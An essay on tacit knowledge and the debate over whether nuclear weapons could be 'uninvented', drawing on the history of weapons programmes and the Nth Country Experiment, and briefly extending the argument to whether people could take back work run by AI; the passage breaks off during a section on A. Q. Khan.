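# Tacit knowledge, the uninvention of nuclear weapons, and whether people could take back work run by AI

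## What does it mean to say a weapon could be uninvented?

A technology is uninvented when so much of the practical knowledge behind it is lost that anyone who wants it again must partly reinvent it. The idea is part of a debate about nuclear weapons, which the United States first built in 1945. Over the next fifty years the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India each set off nuclear explosions. Most observers believe Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also gained the ability to do so, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

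Many writers on disarmament concluded from this record that "you can't uninvent the bomb". Governments may take their warheads apart, but the knowledge of how to make them will remain. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, a team of American defence and foreign policy scholars, likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". Jonathan Schell, who campaigned for abolition, also held that nobody can erase the knowledge. Some strategists have built a policy on this premise, called "virtual deterrence", in which states that had given up their warheads would still deter one another because each could start production again. The security analyst Christopher Ford doubted that restarting would be easy. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* includes his warning that weapons design can be "terribly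 hard to re-learn after a long absence".

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if design work stops, and no new generation of designers learns from the old one, the world will have uninvented the bomb "in an important (though qualified) sense". They were disputing a view about weapons, but just as much a view of science as impersonal and cumulative, in which a result, once published, belongs to everyone and is never lost. They conceded that if this view of science were complete, there would be little reason to doubt the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, since half a century of publication had made it impossible to take back much of the relevant physics.

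### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, symbols or files and pass on without personal contact. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by practice, or by working with those who have it.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*, and he gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Children learn to ride by being shown and then practicing, not by following a list of instructions. Polanyi thought that every skill has some tacit elements, which is why, according to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he rated apprenticeship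 to a master far above instruction as a way of learning one.

The definition covers two situations, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to preserve a skill. Practitioners may have left something out of the manual because nobody asked or because they did not know it mattered, and a patient observer could still record it. In other cases a complete record may be impossible, and the sociologist Harry Collins argued that all knowledge, however pure, contains some of this second sort. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) uses school algebra as an example. A teacher can dictate the rule "change side, change sign" in a week, but nobody can dictate a full set of rules for when one x means the same as another. Even a list of every past use of the symbol would not tell a pupil how to use it next time.

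### A laser that nobody built from the journals

Collins then studied how one piece of equipment, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, spread among the laboratories that wanted it. It is a gas laser that runs at about normal air pressure. Other designs at the time had stalled at around half that. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The device was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and a person who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed members of each at length, and later did the same at five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

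By then much had been written on the subject. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. One visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home went back or telephoned. Intermediaries who had not built the laser themselves could not help. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from such a person, who "had all the particulars".

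Part of the difficulty was that the successful builders did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for its curved electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

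Some of what the journals lacked was secret rather than tacit, which weakens the study as evidence. The universities were competing, and one scientist told Collins that he gave visitors the truth but not the whole truth. A member of Origin said that authors publish enough to show they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Collins also acknowledged that he had picked a field likely to show the effect because it was new and experimental. He did not claim that building from publications was impossible. When he wrote, an American group was trying to do so from an unusually thorough article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the group had begun by telephoning the authors. The failed intermediaries are the part of the study hardest to explain by secrecy, though there were only two.

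### The steps of the uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi carried this reasoning from a small laser to some of the largest technical programmes that governments have ever run. In the book chapter that grew out of their article, MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, make an argument with five steps:

1. Designing and producing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
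2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice and shared work. Documents cannot carry all of it.
3. Design and production stop for a long time, say two generations.
4. The people who hold the tacit knowledge fall out of practice, retire and die without having trained successors, and the knowledge dies out.
5. Anyone who later wants the weapons back has the documents, the diagrams and perhaps some surviving hardware, but cannot simply copy from them. The missing skills have to come from fresh trial and error, so the work is closer to reinvention than to copying.

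The main disagreement with the common claim is over step 1. The Harvard group wrote that if every arsenal were gone, people would still know how to reinvent the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that this assumes the necessary knowledge would survive intact, which they doubt. They draw on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories and on the histories of the programmes, and they call this evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

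The way weapons expertise has spread gives some support to step 2. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, observed that almost every successful nuclear state sent some of its scientists to foreign laboratories in its programme's early years and then brought them home. This shows that these governments valued personal training highly, but not that they would have failed without it.

The two generations in step 3 are an illustration that MacKenzie and Spinardi do not base on any measurement. The last practitioners, and anyone they taught late in their careers, would have retired or died in roughly that time. A shorter halt could still seriously damage the tacit knowledge needed to build the weapons.

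As for step 5, they accept that people can sometimes recover a lost skill. Some modern archaeologists believe they have relearned how to make flint tools as Palaeolithic people did, long after industrial societies had lost the craft. But the archaeologists didn't have sufficient instructions to follow, so they may have created a new skill that yields similar tools. Weapons designers have had a better check, because a test explosion either works or fails. A ban on testing would take that check away from anyone trying to relearn weapons design.

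### What MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the kind of knowledge found in textbooks, such as the physics, is here to stay, short of social catastrophe. They do not say whether a long halt is desirable or likely.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also list three reasons to expect that a later programme would be easier than the first. Its staff would know from the start that the task is possible, which the wartime scientists did not. They could draw on tacit knowledge from related fields, such as civilian nuclear power and conventional military technology. And they might accept a much cruder weapon than any past programme wanted. Nobody has tested that last possibility, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule it out.

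These concessions leave a claim about time and effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a return to nuclear arms and so may make a disarmed world more stable. If even a state with full records needs years to rebuild its weapons, and must also produce new nuclear material, inspectors and intelligence agencies might well notice before it finishes. Because the loss of tacit knowledge would only slow rearmament, they do not rely on it alone. Lasting abolition, they argue, would also require that nuclear materials be controlled and that governments no longer want the weapons.

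Later work on disarmament treats uninvention as a matter of degree. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, places disarmament measures on a spectrum according to how hard they would be to undo. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which people stop making or using a technology but everything needed to resume is still in place, and strong decline, in which the materials or the people who had the skills are gone. He grants that, at any point on the spectrum, a state willing to rebuild whatever the time, difficulty and cost would probably manage it. An "uninvented" weapon is therefore one that would be slow and expensive to get back, and we need evidence to determine how slow and how expensive.

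### Three kinds of loss

Steps 3 and 4 run together several processes that work at different speeds and call for different remedies.

Skill decay is the decline in a person's ability through lack of practice. It affects a surgeon who has not operated for five years, or a pilot who always leaves the flying to the autopilot. The person is still there and has some skill left to build on, so the obvious remedy is more practice.

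Organisational forgetting is the decline in what an organisation can do as practice stops, people leave and routines lapse. It can happen even if no individual has become less able, because the able people have moved to other jobs or no longer work together, and some of their knowledge may have belonged to the group rather than to any one person. Ritchie lists causes that researchers have identified, including retirements and career changes, lost data, and written procedures that degrade over time. The weapons laboratories may have experienced this during the three-year voluntary halt in American testing that began in 1958. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to rely more on computer programs and to trust the output more, especially as some senior people left. One recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they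 had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The episode shows that an organisation can become more confident when it has less reason to be, though it may owe as much to a scientific mistake as to forgetting, and the veterans were recalling it some thirty years later.

Generational loss is the disappearance of a skill because the last people who have it leave before training successors. After that, no one is left who could be retrained or consulted. The full conclusion of the uninvention argument depends on this kind of loss, and small communities are the most vulnerable to it. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American weapons designers, and that the number was falling.

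The three kinds often occur together, but evidence about one is weak evidence about another. We can't learn how long an institution would need to rebuild a team by measuring how quickly individuals get rusty. If an institution succeeds in rebuilding with help from retired staff, we learn little about what would happen once they had died.

### From weapons to work run by AI

People can lose a skill without deciding to give it up. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons were more likely to be uninvented by accident than deliberately, with governments keeping their weapons while much of the skill behind them disappeared. People could lose other skills in the same way if they handed the work to machines. MacKenzie and Spinardi mentioned artificial intelligence only in passing, as a field in which tacit knowledge was a major obstacle, because programmers cannot write down what experts cannot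 state. Developers have since partly overcome this obstacle by training systems on examples, so people can now hand over work that they could never have fully described.

An AI-run function is work that people no longer do routinely and in which AI systems make most of the decisions. Taking it back means people resume the work, at an acceptable standard, without the AI system that ran it. Suppose a tax office has an AI system assess difficult returns for forty years. The statutes, manuals and case files would still exist, as physics textbooks would after nuclear disarmament, but the officials who knew when a set of accounts looked wrong would have retired.

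The comparison with weapons is imperfect. When a country stops making warheads, everyone involved knows that the work has stopped. In the tax office, the assessments would keep arriving, perhaps better than before, so nobody would have an everyday reason to notice that people could no longer produce them. The system might also use methods that no official had ever used, in which case there would be no earlier human skill to recover. But both cases share the difficulty in step 5, which is working out what people would need to relearn, beyond what is in the files, to take back work they had stopped doing.

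## What evidence shows that building the bomb took unwritten skill?

The uninvention argument starts from the claim that people need tacit as well as explicit knowledge to design and make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not test this by experiment, because no country has given up the skill for two generations and then tried to recover it. They gathered three kinds of indirect evidence: the history of the wartime project that built the first bombs, interviews with people who had worked in the weapons laboratories, and the histories of countries that built the bomb later. If physics and a good diagram were enough, anyone with both and the nuclear material should have found the work straightforward, and a copy should have come out much like the original.

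### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

The United States set up the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1943 to design an atomic bomb. That April the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on what physicists already knew, including the basic idea of the bomb. Much remained to be measured, but the scientists trusted their theory enough to predict that an atomic bomb could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one.

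Some physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design and build. Eugene Wigner, a theoretical physicist, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plan for the laboratory, with room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

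Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors in Washington State. But jobs the founders had thought routine also turned out to be hard. They had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces, but did most of the design and testing themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were used to handling very small things, to work with tiny samples of plutonium. Then in 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the reactors differed in a crucial respect from the samples they had been studying. They had to abandon the weapon they had planned for it, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned.

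The replacement design required the physicists to work in fluid dynamics, a field that few of them knew well. According to an official history written in 1946, their early work on it was too formal and mathematical. The history credits conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British scientist with long experience of the subject, for most of the "simple intuitive considerations" that gave the team a physical understanding of the problem. The laboratory also had a mathematical model, but the staff did not entirely trust it, and their experiments went less well than it predicted.

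The recruits knew nothing about making bombs, but they had plenty of practical skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Dennis points out that almost every technically minded young man in the United States between the wars had built and modified amateur radios. They had learned to solder, find faults and read circuit diagrams, and graduate school had added to these skills. Much of the tacit knowledge used at Los Alamos therefore came from other trades and hobbies, so closing the weapons laboratories would not destroy it.

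### What designers told their interviewers

By the 1980s weapons design was much less of an adventure, and some laboratory staff found it bureaucratic or even dull. The laboratories had always had access to the fastest computers in the world. If anyone had managed to turn the skill into explicit knowledge, it should have been their staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees, whom they met between 1989 and 1991, included designers and computing specialists. Most were from Los Alamos or from Livermore in California, the second American weapons laboratory, and two were from the British weapons establishment at Aldermaston.

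The study had limits, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged. They began with people who were well known outside the laboratories and found others through them, so the sample leaned towards senior staff. They discussed only unclassified matters. The conversations often followed what people were willing to talk about, so they could not ask everyone the same questions. They sent interviewees the quotations they hoped to use, and three people withdrew permission.

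The interviewees described their computer programs as powerful but incomplete. A modern program had between 100,000 and a million lines and rested mostly on well-established physics, but one designer said that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another estimated that the programs explained 95 percent of the phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers therefore adjusted the programs to match the results of test explosions, and they did not use a new program until it could reproduce earlier results. They thought a prediction pretty good if the energy released was within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. A test mostly gave one overall result, which several models might fit, and a model that fitted one test could be badly wrong in other conditions.

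Designers filled the gap with judgment, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a program's output to trust, and for how much it mattered that a weapon had aged or that a factory had made it slightly differently. One designer had tried to put this into a classified textbook and failed. "It's too dynamic," he said. His attempt is the closest the study comes to a direct test of whether anyone could write the knowledge down, since he had the expertise, the security clearance and the wish to do it. But he was one person, and he may have meant only that the knowledge changed too fast for a textbook, which does not mean that nobody could put it into words.

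New designers learned by working beside older ones for years, and colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production. A designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore at about the same time, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their proposals. The review process was a form of collective tacit knowledge, which lies in a group's shared practice and is not held by any single member. If the designers had scattered to other jobs, each would have kept his own experience, but they could no longer have corrected one another.

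The factories also relied on judgment. Parts inevitably picked up small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away would have been far too expensive. The factories reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. In 1987 three Livermore scientists told Congress that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that a factory could replicate a weapon, and that production workers learned to "bridge the gaps in specifications". Their report also argued for continued nuclear testing, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

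### Countries that began with somebody else's design

If the skill was partly tacit, a country with only documents should have had to rediscover most of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled rough chronologies of the known programmes, and the table gives the five best-documented ones.

| Programme | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier team? | Began by copying? |
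|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

The Soviet case is the most useful, because the Soviet team had documents from the American project but nobody who had worked on it. A country that took up nuclear weapons again after its last designers had died would be in much the same position. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's papers. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American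 one would be safer.

When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design centre, he was asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Although Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, it took slightly longer than the American one had. Khariton recalled that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The engineering caused the most trouble, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer became Khariton's deputy to take charge of it. Fuchs's papers helped by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Khariton had some reason to play down his debt to a spy, but that would not explain why the project needed so many people.

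Britain had both a manual for the American bomb and more than twenty members of the British mission who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them helped to compile the manual from memory after Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the bomb without repeating the work. Fuchs was especially helpful because he had an outstanding memory of Los Alamos from spying on it and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers away with him.

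The British could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they knew much less about how to make it, since nobody in the group had worked on every part of the project. In 1944 planners expected a post-war atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team often had to invent techniques for making parts, and the women on the production line then had to practise them until they were reliable.

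The British case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money to spend on producing nuclear material. The British also chose some of the differences between their weapon and the American one, so those differences are not necessarily failures to copy it. They thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb, so they changed the design to let the crew finish assembling it in flight.

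Neither France nor China seems to have tried to copy an earlier weapon. French physicists who took part in the wartime project had worked on nuclear material, not weapons design. France employed more than 750 people on its bomb in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and three times as many two years later. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but broke its promise. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers left in 1960, they left behind some shredded but legible data. The main difficulties in both countries seem to have been practical problems with engineering and materials.

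Pakistan may have received more explicit help than any of the others. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a Chinese test. Pakistani scientists still reportedly needed several years to master it. One official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis draws the same lesson from the Soviet and British programmes, where he thinks people reinvented tacit knowledge more than they transferred it.

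These countries had more hands-on teaching than the table suggests. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, though not in weapons design. According to Carrigan, South Africa already had physicists who understood the theory, and it sent some of them to American and European laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what they learned was about peaceful nuclear technology, but it gave them practical experience they could not have gained from reading. The early programmes show that a state can build a bomb without being taught by bomb designers, but not that it can build one without being taught by anybody.

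### Which objections survive

While designing its bomb, each country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium), which usually took far more money and people than the design did. China's nine years are therefore very weak evidence of how hard it was to acquire design skill. How long a programme took also depended on its urgency and equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept all this, and say that nobody can use these histories to calculate how long it takes to design a weapon. For the same reasons, we can't use the table to estimate how long a disarmed state would need to relearn the skill.

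Two cases come closer to separating the difficulty of designing a bomb from the difficulty of getting the materials. The first is the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952 and could draw on the American stock of fissile material. Its cleared staff could see the diagrams and data that Los Alamos had produced, but few of them had ever designed a weapon, and strained relations with Los Alamos limited cooperation. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first did not knock down the tower that held the device. The third, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955. Dennis takes this as evidence that capable people with full access to classified documents could still lack the skill to make a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi are more cautious, because Livermore had chosen not to copy what Los Alamos had done, and its failures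 were partly a result of that ambition.

Pakistan is the other case. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave it bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, and he judges that this help did little to speed up the programme. If he is right, Pakistan still needed years of work despite having a proven design and the material to build it, as the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. But the evidence comes from the press and unnamed officials, and one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources doubted their account of the Pakistani programme.

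As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every country's first test outside the United States succeeded, which they concede counts against a strong version of their view. If the skill were very hard to acquire without a teacher, some of these tests should have failed. But these governments, unlike Livermore, which could take more risks, had spent so heavily on fissile material that they had good reason to design with great care. Their successes may therefore reflect caution as much as skill.

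Another problem with the interviews is that many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing. Claiming that only experienced people, backed by regular tests, could vouch for the weapons helped their case and defended their jobs. Spinardi (1998) later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people's positions on the content and significance of this kind of knowledge tend to follow their interests. MacKenzie and Spinardi defend their evidence by noting that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. They add that the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough, and some gave good reasons why they were not. These points are fairly convincing on whether the skill exists, but they do much less to settle how important it is, which is where the two sides' interests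 diverge.

Most of the interviewees had also spent their careers on sophisticated, compact weapons with narrow margins for error, where everyone agrees that experience matters. With larger and simpler weapons, one of them said, much of the physics is "quite forgiving". A country starting again after a long gap would probably begin with something simple, so the interviews are better evidence of how hard it is to maintain a modern arsenal than of how hard it is to build a first bomb. Evidence about first bombs has to come from Los Alamos and the programmes that followed it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also think that tacit knowledge counts for less in going from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years over that step, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France took longer, at eight.

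The physicists at Los Alamos may also have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, perhaps knowledge already in the textbooks of metallurgists and engineers. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the historical record suggests otherwise, but they say so tentatively, because the historians who wrote it were not looking for the difference between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge from another field. An example from Carrigan shows why the question is hard to settle. Iranian engineers with plenty of information on uranium enrichment lost a significant number of machines before they traced the fault to how technicians handled the parts during assembly. Nobody had told them about the problem, but once they knew, they could have explained it to anyone in a sentence.

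Much of what later programmes had to rediscover may likewise have been knowledge that people could have written down but didn't. That would make it easier to preserve than the uninvention argument assumes, because a government that wanted to keep its options open could have it recorded before the staff left. The failed textbook and the testimony about factory documents suggest that some of the knowledge was harder to record, but nobody has measured how much. The boundary between written and unwritten knowledge also shifts as people turn skills into written procedures or build them into machines that others can buy. However, Iraq bought a good deal of such equipment before 1991 and still had no weapon.

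MacKenzie and Spinardi did not consider these qualifications decisive, and concluded that tacit knowledge plays an important role in weapons design. That is a fair conclusion from the evidence above, as long as it does not mean that states starting without such knowledge cannot build the bomb. Three states built it without extensive contact with people who had already done so, and at least one of them took only a year longer than the Americans. As Dennis argues, a programme that lacks the skill will probably still succeed, but it is likely to have more early failures, cost more and take longer.

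### Materials and motives

Such a delay matters only if a government wants nuclear weapons and can get the material for them, so MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rely on lost skill alone. When they were writing, alarming but inconclusive reports suggested that fissile material was leaking out of the former Soviet Union. Every established programme had spent years producing its own. A state or terrorist group that could buy the material would skip the most visible and expensive part of the work, and its lack of skill would be one of the few remaining barriers. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that policy had concentrated on controlling materials, perhaps because materials are physical, and had neglected tacit knowledge and the reasons states want the bomb.

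To think about those reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi borrowed an idea from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how innovators win support for a new technology by changing what other people want. Sociologists in this school call the process the translation of interests, and had used the idea mainly to explain how inventions succeed. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that undoing an invention must involve the same process. Governments would have to come to see themselves as safer without the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted that verbal persuasion alone could bring this about, and they did not claim to know what would. Ritchie has since taken up this line of thinking. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of unmaking a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

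South Africa is the only country in MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison to have given up its nuclear weapons. It did so in the early 1990s because its government no longer wanted them. According to Carrigan, its nuclear energy and enrichment programmes were still at the core of its economy in 2007. Much of the relevant skill could survive in those industries.

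## Can documents, purchased machines or AI advice replace hands-on skill?

The early bomb programmes learned much of their craft by practice, but a government starting again today would have more published knowledge and could buy machines that do what technicians once did by hand. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to run it. Sociologists call such a device a black box because its users don't need to know what goes on inside.

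MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that weapons work has changed in the same way. By 1995 anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories used in the early 1970s, and could also buy programs derived from the laboratories' own. If this continued, a later halt would destroy less tacit knowledge, and the uninvention argument would weaken.

But the people who make the machines also need skills. Thousands of laboratories use PCR machines, so the industry that makes them would survive if any one customer closed. A machine built only for weapons factories could go out of production along with the weapons.

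### Knowing that a task can be done

A halt would also leave people knowing that the weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi discuss this in terms of "hardness", meaning how difficult a task is, and point out that people learn about hardness by watching others. A child who has seen her older sister ride a bicycle still has to learn to balance, but she is less likely to decide after a few falls that nobody could do it.

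Governments learned from one another's success that a bomb was feasible. During the war British and American physicists were confident, even overconfident, that one could be built, while their French, German and Soviet colleagues mostly were not. The Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme only in 1945. Britain's test in 1952 suggested to the French that building a bomb was easier than they had assumed, and China's in 1964 showed developing countries that a state could do so without being highly industrialised. Doubts about feasibility also delayed the American hydrogen bomb, but no later programme had to overcome them.

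People are unlikely ever to stop believing that nuclear weapons are feasible, which limits how far the weapons could be uninvented. That belief would make it easier for a later programme to win political support. The programme could also concentrate on one design, whereas the wartime project pursued more than one in case the first choice failed. Its staff would still have to do the work, though, and they couldn't tell how many people it would take just from being confident that it was possible.

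### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began a direct test of how far a newcomer could get toward building a nuclear weapon using public documents. American analysts worried about which country would get the bomb next and called it the "Nth country", so the test became known as the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government records, has posted the surviving papers.

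Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. The laboratory asked them for a "credible" design for a weapon that, if built in small numbers, would give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing help, but nothing secret. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an experienced designer might give something away by raising an eyebrow.

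When the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper. Anonymous bomb designers then calculated what would have happened and sent back the results, according to *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) in the popular science magazine Nautilus.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years of part-time work. The physicists had a complete first design by the end of 1965, and in April 1967 they were ready for a "hypothetical test" of the final one. They then briefed officials at government agencies and laboratories. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their last briefing, when James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

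The best evidence against the tacit-knowledge theory is that three people who had never been taught by a weapons designer worked out a design for a first bomb from published sources, with far fewer staff than any national programme. Dobson, one of the three, said their advantage over the wartime physicists was that "we knew it could work". Nautilus concludes that new nuclear states are limited by material, not scientific know-how. That is probably right for designing a simple first weapon on paper.

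But the experiment also gave the physicists things that a country without weapons experts would lack, most importantly a reliable source of answers. Experienced people told them the results of their imaginary experiments, which could not fail through a technician's mistake. These people also knew enough to judge the final design. Dobson and Selden thought it would work without a test, but they did not know they were right until Frank told them. If all the experienced designers had died, the only way to find out would have been to build the device and set it off.

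The choice of physicists also mattered. Asked in a briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three also listed "possible security leaks" that they had come across at the laboratory and in print. The declassified version omits the details of these leaks, so outsiders cannot tell how much they helped.

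Even the verdict on the design was not unanimous. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, wrote a critique, but the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction makes their objections hard to follow. One objection that is still readable is about the type of bomb. The physicists had chosen the more difficult of the two types used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Eby and Germain thought this was a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

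Nobody built the device that Dobson and Selden designed. Journalists who later interviewed them reported that the design had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make it. But in their own report, the physicists assumed that a real country would need specialised plants and workshops. The estimate for producing the plutonium alone was about $60 million for construction and about $10 million a year for operation, with several hundred staff. Even with a manual for the American bomb, Britain's factories had to invent ways of making the parts. Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult".

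Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, shifted his emphasis in a similar way. In the 1970s he argued publicly that a small group with the nuclear material could make a crude weapon using readily available equipment. He later co-wrote an analysis acknowledging that the necessary procedures were in print but warning that they would probably not go smoothly without "someone with experience in the particular techniques".

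### What Iraq bought

Iraq tried to make up for its lack of hands-on skill by buying equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors examined its weapons programme in unprecedented detail, and MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the results as a test of whether purchased equipment can replace experience.

The programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had money, high priority, plenty of computing power and a fairly large pool of trained scientists and engineers. Its staff searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained weapons-related software. Companies in at least seven countries, most of them German, sold it specialised workshop equipment and measuring instruments. Yet by 1991 it had no weapon. One assessment described its "lack of skilled personnel" as its critical weakness.

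The inspectors found at least five Iraqi designs. An American weapons designer thought all of them primitive, though each was better than the one before. Western experts thought the designs were heading in an unsafe direction, and one inspector said he wouldn't want to be around if the device fell off his desk. So the Iraqis knew the physics and had many of the machines, and were slowly working out the rest for themselves.

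Iraq had other problems besides a lack of skill. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply its plutonium, leaving it with a harder way to get material for a bomb. Governments intercepted some of its orders, and its designers probably had to make the bomb small enough to fit on a missile. Experts still disagree about how close Iraq was to building one. Nobody can say how much of the delay came from inexperience, but Iraq is good evidence that a large budget and plenty of technical documents do not remove the need for experienced people.

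Iraq fits Dennis's description of missing tacit knowledge as a "show slower", something that delays a weapons programme without stopping it. He thinks Western intelligence misread Iraq because it misjudged the Iraqis' skill. Analysts expected them to start from the point other states had reached, not to repeat the work of the 1940s with an enrichment method the Americans had used during the Second World War.

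### When documents slow a programme down

Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that borrowed documents can even leave a programme worse off. His main example is A. Q. Khan, who stole plans for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the European consortium Urenco, took them to Pakistan, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

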